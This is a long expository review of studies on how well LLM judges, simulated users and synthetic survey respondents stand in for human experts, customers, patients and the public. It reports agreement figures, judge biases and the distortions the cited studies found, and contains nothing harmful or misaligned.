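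GPT-4o was close to a human rater on some tasks and useless on others, including a medical safety dataset where its kappa was close to zero. This was partly because models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict on medical questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable responses with random ones. Rewording the prompts, adding worked examples or telling the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve the results.

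On tasks with graded scores, every model correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. But experts and non-experts had mostly judged different material, so the experts' tasks may simply have been harder. Szymanski and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts and lay people judge the same answers, and they found the same pattern. They suggest that language models resemble lay people because much of the human feedback used to train the models comes from lay people. If that is right, a judge that agrees well with crowd raters may share their blind spots.

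### Whether the judge knows the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested a simple explanation for many of these failures, which is that a judge can't reliably grade an answer to a question it can't answer itself. They took 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and wrote 160 difficult ones about business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as right or wrong. Five of the models then graded the same answers.

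Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, agreement rose to 0.67 when it was given a correct answer written by a person, but only to 0.24 when it was given an answer it had written itself. Llama 3.3's agreement on the questions it had got wrong similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.72 with a human-written answer.

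GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for these questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3, but the reference answer was 0. A judge that relies on this reference will penalize every model that answers correctly.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the analysts when given human-written reference answers than GPT-4o did when given machine-written ones. The judges mostly lacked knowledge of the right answer, which a reference answer or a good list of criteria supplies. Current models could answer many more of these questions, so they would probably grade them better. But developers most need reliable grades on questions at the limit of what models can do, where a judge is most likely to be wrong itself.

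Omissions in an answer are especially hard to notice because nothing in the text points to them. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models (GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and the medical model OpenBioLLM) to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. In one dataset, clinicians had noted what was missing from 540 answers and how much harm each omission could do.

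The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached only 0.56 on the clinicians' dataset. On a second dataset, from OpenAI's HealthBench, the highest valid result was 0.66. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference verdicts for that dataset by applying criteria that clinicians wrote, so the result does not directly compare the judge with clinicians. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers in either dataset to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

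Even when judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on a patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted a warning about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. At least half of the judges' false alarms concerned details that clinicians did not consider essential. When judges missed an incomplete answer, they often had not noticed the omission at all.

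DeLucia and colleagues also had models write a checklist for each question in the clinicians' dataset. Judges that used these checklists had AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. The experts' criteria in *PRBench* worked much better, although the two studies used different questions and judges. A checklist probably helps only if its author knows what the answer should contain.

### Biases of LLM judges

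Judges also respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is good, the best known being the order in which the answers appear, their length and their tone. Developers can correct for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, and for length by adjusting the scores statistically. Tone is harder to correct for, because clear and confident writing is partly a real virtue.

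JUDGE-BENCH includes two sets of comparisons in which the judge has to choose the answer that follows an instruction. In the adversarial set, the wrong answer is often superficially attractive. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary set but 0.58 on the adversarial one, and the smaller Mixtral 8x7B's fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Stronger models seem to resist an attractive style better, but it can still mislead even GPT-4o.

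Many judges also favor their own answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared medical specialists with three recent judges on the same pairs of anonymous answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but not about how the others ranked. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered roughly 73% of the pairs of systems the same way as the specialists, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched them on 63%. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers and matched them on only 40%, which is worse than random ordering. All three judges tended to exaggerate the differences between systems.

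Part of self-preference could come from error rather than favoritism, because a model that makes a mistake in its answer is likely to believe the same mistake when it grades that answer. This fits the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that human-written reference answers reduce self-preference. Hiding the name of the system that wrote an answer does not help the model notice such a mistake.

Using several judges from different companies can dilute each one's preference for its own answers, but not a bias they all share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether AI systems respond with appropriate caution when a medical question leaves out important facts. Four judges and two clinicians assessed 50 of the responses. The table compares the judges with the stricter clinician.

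| Judge | Accepted a response the clinician rejected | Rejected a response the clinician accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 |

All four judges were too lenient, so a majority vote among them would probably be too lenient as well. The gap would look smaller if they were compared with an average clinician instead of the stricter one, and 50 responses is a small sample. But leniency is a bad error if the judge's job is to keep unsafe advice from patients.

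### Current models in medicine

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covered 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely across tasks, scoring rules and models. These differences persist with newer models. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini score answers to several sets of clinical cases, using the same scoring rules as physicians.

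On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with the physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, Gemini's agreement rate was 68%, compared with 67% among the physicians. On difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 was the best judge at 87%, but this was below the physicians' 92%.

These figures are for the best judge on each set, which was not always the same one. On the Landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. A developer who chose Claude for its results on emergency cases would have had a very poor judge for the Landmark ones. Claude would also have made the tested systems look much worse than they were, since it gave the answers an average score of 57%, while Gemini and the physicians both gave 74%.

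To choose a judge for a new set of cases, developers need some verdicts from physicians on those cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, built a benchmark of AI-written second opinions on 300 difficult cases. They set aside 110 cases for physicians to rate, used the ratings to calibrate their LLM judge separately on each criterion, and kept the other 190 for the evaluation.

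## Do simulated users predict how real users fare and what they think?

Simulated users can rank AI assistants roughly as people would, at a small fraction of the cost. But they tend to overstate how successful customer-service agents are with people, and they poorly predict how members of the public fare when asking a chatbot for medical advice. Playing a user is harder than judging a finished text, as an LLM judge does, because a simulated user writes half of the conversation, and its mistakes also change what the AI system does next.

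### A tau-bench conversation

Tau-bench, released in 2024, is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions for each task. The agent has company rules to follow and can search and change a database of orders or flights.

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The simulated customer reads its instructions and writes an opening message. The agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The simulated customer gives the name and ZIP code and says it doesn't remember the order number. The agent finds the order in the database. The customer then confirms the return and asks for a refund through PayPal, and the agent records the change.

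When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state. If the instructions told the customer to ask for information, such as the total refund, the program also checks that the agent's messages contain it. The agent passes only if everything matches.

### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran 31 language models as simulated customers on the same tasks. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

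The person who returned the air purifier answered the agent's questions with "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the record and had to ask again, and the customer needed eight messages to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer in polite full sentences, needed three. The other conversations showed similar differences:

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
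| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People were also blunter when something went wrong. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found.

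The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models produced a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following the instructions.

The participants also rated the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey and rated the agent higher than they did, by 1.11 points on a three-point question about how human it seemed and by 0.83 points on a five-point question about using it again. It rated the agent slightly lower than participants did on whether it had completed the task.

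Tau-bench's automatic score is itself a proxy, and it was only weakly related to participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the scoring program accepts only one final database state, even if another would satisfy the customer, and because some tau-bench tasks contain errors. But customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong item. The shop's manager might then agree with the automatic score. Which judgment matters more depends on whether the target overseer is the shop or the customer.

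### How the User-Sim Index works

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe the customer's behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and asks questions, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages, and each measure is scored as

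similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity score for politeness is 48. Its score for very short messages is only 7.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates at each level. The calibration error is the average size of these gaps, with more weight given to levels with more tasks. An error of 12 percentage points gives a score of 88. The sixth score measures in a similar way how close the simulator's survey ratings are to people's.

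The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which serves as a noise ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and the worst scored 46.9. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT series.

The index can mislead a developer who only wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because its messages did not resemble people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger calibration error, 11.9 points. Communication style has a large influence on the ranking because simulators differed much more in style (scores from 22 to 61) than in calibration (mostly 81 to 92). Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the index's parts separately. They also warn that some parts are crude, since the score for reactions to errors counts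 certain words even where the agent has made no error.

They then tried to make GPT-5-mini act more human with a new prompt, which included instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate at 7%, rose to 13%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of a single prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

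### Differences between groups of users

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that the choice of simulator affects tau-bench results. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

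The researchers then had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. Most groups had about 40 participants, and each participant did four tasks. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the agent had succeeded 50.0% of the time on these tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
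| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall simulated success rate almost exactly matched the real one. The calibration error for this group was still 11.7 points, because the simulator overestimated success at some levels of difficulty and underestimated it at others. Chance accounts for part of this error, since with about 80 conversations at each level, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of 4 or 5 points. The age groups and countries have fewer conversations, so small differences between them mean little.

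Chance does not explain the large difference between the two dialect groups, which were of similar size. The difference in success rates also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, all the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw only the simulated rate of 50% would not know that the agent served one group much worse than the other.

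Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. The customer alone was at fault in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers, while the agent alone was at fault in 24% and 49%, respectively. When people were at fault, they had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's mistakes and too little into helping confused customers.

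Changing the prompt had mixed results here too. An instruction to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

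### The direction of the error

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make tau-bench too easy. Seshadri and colleagues report that tests with simulated customers underestimate the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks (0%, versus 30.8% with people in the United States) and overestimate it on a set of moderately difficult ones (60%, versus 39.0% with people).

Much of this disagreement may come from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, sorted the tasks by the number of successes, and compared those same success rates with people's. People could not do worse than the simulated customers on the hardest tasks, which had no simulated successes, or better on the easiest, which had five out of five. Luck also affects the sorting, since a task that simulated customers complete 20% of the time has about a one in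 three chance of failing five times in a row. When the researchers reran the tasks with the less polite prompt, 11 of the 18 changed group. They attribute this to the prompt, but some tasks would probably have moved without it. A fresh set of simulated runs after the sorting would have shown how much was luck.

Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the average success rate across all their simulators, which depends much less on a few lucky runs. Their claim that the test is too easy also rests on overall success rates rather than on particular levels of difficulty, and on that measure the two studies mostly agree. *Lost in Simulation* used three tasks at each of six levels, which makes its simulated success rate 50.0%. That is higher than the 45.2% for US participants and the rates in the other three countries, but not higher than the rate for speakers of Standard American English.

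The studies also used different agents and tasks. Zhou and colleagues had an LLM judge how well participants played their roles, and kept only the conversations that passed. If careless participants fail more often, this filtering raised the success rate among people and made the gap look smaller.

The "real users" in both studies were paid participants who played customers from written instructions. They had no real product to return and lost nothing if the agent failed. Genuine customers may have to search for an order number, and they may lose patience or give up, but they may also know better what they want than someone following a script. Neither study shows how well simulated users predict how genuine customers fare.

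### Tutoring and writing

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 Mechanical Turk workers either solved a math problem with an AI tutor or wrote a document with an AI assistant. The workers chose their own problems and topics, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the workers in new conversations with the same nine assistants, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

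The researchers divided each task's conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty level for tutoring or document type for writing. They then compared the groups' average ratings from people with those from the simulation. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between the two was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of the worker it was playing, including message length, how the person gave feedback and, for writing, what kind of document they wanted. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for one with a person.

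GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulation was meant to match, so the profile could contain clues about how well the assistant had done. For example, a student may ask for many clarifications because the tutor is confusing. The test also doesn't show how well the method works for people whose conversations the developer has never seen.

Another weakness of the writing result is that people rated all the assistants about equally for writing, except for two weak models from the Phi-3 family. If people put all six Phi-3 groups last, a simulation that also put them last but ordered the rest at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.5. When Dou and colleagues later used simulated writers to compare 18 assistants, 17 received average conversation ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, differences too small to help much in choosing among good assistants.

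Some of the remaining error comes from GPT-4o's ratings rather than the simulated users. When GPT-4o rated the original conversations with people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. When simulated users also replaced the people, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was larger for writing, where users bring more of their own ideas.

People also got different results with the same tutor. In 34 cases, two workers used the same tutor for the same math problem, and in about a third of these, one reached the right answer and the other did not. This variation puts a low limit on how accurately any method can predict individual results.

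### Models trained to imitate users

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that chatbots make poor simulated users because developers have trained them to be helpful assistants. They trained a user language model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. During training, the model received a short summary of what the user wanted and learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, including when the user would end the conversation.

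UserLM-8b sounds much more like a person than GPT-4o does. A program that detects AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b also stayed in the user's role more reliably. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with about 6% for UserLM-8b.

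The researchers then had both models play users who needed help with 65 coding and math tasks. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no people do the same tasks, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b often added requirements that were not in the task, and it gave the assistant about 76% of the task's information, compared with about 85% from GPT-4o. The assistant may therefore fail in these conversations because of the simulator's mistakes.

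UserLM-8b did badly when Zhou and colleagues tested it on tau-bench, with an index of 62.0 compared with GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It had learned to follow short descriptions of a goal, which may have prepared it poorly for tau-bench's detailed instructions.

A simulator also has to react realistically to systems that are worse than those it learned from. Google researchers report some success with this in *ConvApparel*, a collection of conversations about shopping for clothes. Their simulator learned only from conversations with a good system, but it changed its behavior much as real users did when a system gave poor responses.

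### Digital twins of shoppers

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) tested whether simulated users can predict what particular people do. Forty people each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, to complete two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for at most $400. The researchers built a digital twin of each person from a survey about their background, habits and personality, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the twin in the same tasks. Digital twins more often answer surveys, but these had to browse, chat and choose a product.

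People and twins both sent Rufus about two messages per session, but a twin chose the same product as its person in only 1.3% of sessions (one in 80). The twins looked at more of the recommended products than people did, and their steps had little in common with their person's. The researchers report a score of 0.9 out of 1 for predicting whether people would buy something, but every participant bought something, so a program that always predicted a purchase would have scored 1.

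The study did not test how often the same person would choose the same product again. Many similar monitors were on sale, so people might often choose a different one, and some of the mismatch may be noise. Average ratings for trust, helpfulness and several other qualities did not differ significantly between people and twins, but similar averages don't show that each twin predicts its own person's opinion. People were more satisfied than the twins with the products they chose. They also complained about problems that the twins rarely mentioned, such as being shown clothes for the wrong gender, so a developer looking for faults would have learned more from the people.

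### Members of the public seeking medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient in everyday medical situations. Participants read descriptions of the situations, chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any other source they would normally use at home.

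Doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the three chatbots. After seeing the results, they added an experiment in which GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same chatbots.

| | Chose the best course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 56.3% | 94.9% |
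| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People using the chatbots | less than 44.2% | less than 34.5% |

People who used the chatbots chose the best course of action about as often as people who used other sources, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The simulated patients did much better than people at both.

The simulated patients' results were also poor predictors of which cases people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while people's answers varied much more. People were right only about 20 to 33 percentage points more often on cases that simulated patients always got right than on cases they always got wrong. How often simulated patients named relevant conditions was unrelated to how often people did. With only ten cases per chatbot,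 these estimates are imprecise, but they don't support using simulated results to predict people's.

People had trouble both giving the chatbots information and using their suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of these people mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots still named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested about two conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

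Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, but it could probably still recognize a sensible diagnosis when a chatbot suggested one. A realistic simulated patient would have to make the wrong decisions that people make, as well as write like them. The study tested only one simulator, and all three chatbots date from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at asking about symptoms that people forget to mention, but tests with a simulated patient that volunteers every symptom would not show any such improvement.

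## Can synthetic respondents stand in for the public?

A synthetic respondent is a language model given a description of a person and prompted to answer a survey as that person would. On familiar political questions, samples of synthetic respondents can come within a few percentage points of the national result. They are much less reliable for subgroups, and a short demographic profile barely helps to predict what a particular person will say. A long interview with that person improves predictions of social and political attitudes considerably, but not predictions of choices with real money at stake.

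### How a synthetic survey works

To estimate what share of adults approve of the president using synthetic respondents, a pollster starts with a set of profiles, each listing characteristics such as age, sex, race, education and party. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) took its profiles from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Profiles can also be invented, as long as the mix of people is realistic. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Verasight, a polling company that sells surveys of human panels, divided the population into 21 million combinations of characteristics and drew 1,000 profiles for each state.

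The pollster then gives the model one profile at a time, tells it to answer as that person, and asks the survey question. The model can either choose an answer or give a probability for each option.

Finally, she weights the answers as in an ordinary poll. If the sample has too few young men, each young man counts for more. In an early test with 1,500 real and 1,500 synthetic respondents, Verasight weighted both samples the same way so that the weighting would not create a difference between them.

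Digital twins usually have much longer profiles, which may contain a real person's answers to hundreds of questions or the transcript of an interview.

### Polls and elections

Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, and its predictions matched about 90% of their votes. But a description that includes a person's party is usually enough to predict their vote, and the model's training data may have included coverage of the election.

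In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Making an answer look nearly universal is a serious error for an AI developer who wants to know how many people would object to a product, because it hides the objectors.

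*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Their answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. A pollster can't get that average without running a real survey, but the result means that the models' information about groups made their answers less accurate on balance.

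The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They underestimated or overestimated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

Verasight has found similar problems, though it sells human surveys and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. In its first test, the synthetic sample's estimate of President Trump's approval was only about four points off. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports average errors of roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives an average error of 10 points across all subgroups and says the error could reach 30 points for the smallest ones.

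Verasight's Senate test is useful because the model made its forecasts before the results existed. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the company used GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each profile would vote in 14 competitive races. It later compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the day they were made with the preliminary returns.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
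|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did slightly better than the synthetic sample, and much of the difference comes from the synthetic sample's stronger lean toward Republicans. Removing the average lean from each set of forecasts would leave typical errors of about 6.0 points for the synthetic sample and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a gap that small could easily be luck. Verasight points out that elections are a favorable case for synthetic respondents, because a voter's party and past vote are so informative about how they will vote.

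The subgroup results were weaker. The synthetic respondents usually matched a large poll of voters on the direction of differences between groups but understated their size. They did worst on young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These are the people whose choices are hardest to guess from a party label, and often the ones a campaign most wants to understand.

### Why totals can hide the errors

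Errors on individuals can cancel out in a total, just as errors on groups can. In Verasight's first test, the model wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. If 60% of the sample disapproved, this alone would have raised the approval total by 12 points. The total was only about four points off, so errors in the other direction must have offset most of the increase.

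Subgroup errors can also arise when a model gives everyone the answer that is typical of their group. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women support a policy. A model that always chooses the likelier answer will predict that every man is in favor and every woman is against. With equal numbers of men and women, the total is still correct at 50%, but the gap between the sexes grows from 20 points to 100. If the true figures are 60% and 80%, the same model will predict that everyone is in favor, and the 20-point gap disappears. This can therefore exaggerate some differences and erase others, as Ratto observed, and it produces the nearly universal answers that Pew found.

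Real models are less extreme, but they tend in this direction. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared 1,052 American adults with simulations of them, and have since updated the study using Claude Opus 5.5. When the model was given only a person's demographics, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to the General Social Survey, a major survey of American attitudes, was only 70% of that of the real answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that language models can "flatten" identity groups in this way.

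Demographics also do little to predict an individual's answers, because people with the same profile often disagree. The demographic simulations matched 60.4% of participants' answers, while always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. Simulations based on a short self-description that participants wrote did no better, at 59.7%. In a subset of 200 participants, the demographic simulations agreed with the person they represented 61% of the time, but they agreed 75% of the time with a simulation given no personal information. The profile changed the model's answers somewhat, but they mostly stayed the same as its answers for a generic person.

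Simulated opinions also track political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.26 among the participants. A pollster who relied on such samples would underestimate how many conservatives hold some liberal views, and vice versa. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) examined the same kind of problem in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey.

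### Digital twins in 19 new studies

A longer profile might solve these problems by giving the model more to work with than group membership. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale, using an existing panel of Americans. Each had answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, which took over two hours on average. The study gave GPT-4.1 all of a person's answers to create that person's digital twin.

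They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and asked each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers for each outcome.

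| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full profile clearly improved the correlation but not the accuracy. To explain this, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while one with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the second model ranks the two people correctly. A twin may therefore help to identify who is more likely to buy a product, even if it can't accurately predict how likely they are to do so.

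A correlation of 0.20 is low, but these answers were hard to predict by any method. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles and on up to 650 people's real answers to the target question, and its correlation on other people stayed below 0.29. The twins had no real answers to that question, so they did fairly well by comparison. Much of the problem seems to be that even 500 answers reveal little about how someone will respond to a new, specific question.

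The averages were not reliable either. Twins and people differed by about a third of a standard deviation on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the model or its settings helped little. The alternatives included GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.23.

### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented people. The first, which they call "insufficient individuation", is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

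The researchers also argue that the twins' answers are stereotyped, because a twin with a full profile answered more like a twin with only demographics (an average distance of 0.13 of the scale) than like the real person (0.25). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two simulations by the same model share its assumptions, while a person's answers contain random variation that no simulation can match. The simulations would probably be closer to each other even without stereotyping. The stronger evidence is that full profiles made the twins no more accurate than demographics alone did.

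The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the study calls representation bias. Pew and Ratto likewise found larger errors for some groups, and even a profile with hundreds of answers does not seem to remove this problem.

Compared with people, the twins also gave answers that were more trusting of others and their fairness, more favorable to paying taxes to improve healthcare, and more accepting of hiring algorithms. Their answers also described targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to find out whether the public would accept its AI system could therefore get an answer that is too favorable.

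Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and rational. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, and they didn't fall for some well-known tricks that influence human shoppers. The simulated patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues had a similar problem.

### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues report much better results. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. Participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which provides a noise ceiling.

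For the simulations that used survey answers, the researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict. They also removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. This left 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
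| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulations scored 72.8 against a noise ceiling of 79.5, which is 92% of the ceiling, but guessing the most common answer reaches 75%. Because a high percentage of the ceiling can be misleading, a more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the ceiling a simulation closes. Simulations based on demographics close about 5% of the gap, and those based on the interview and survey together close about two thirds.

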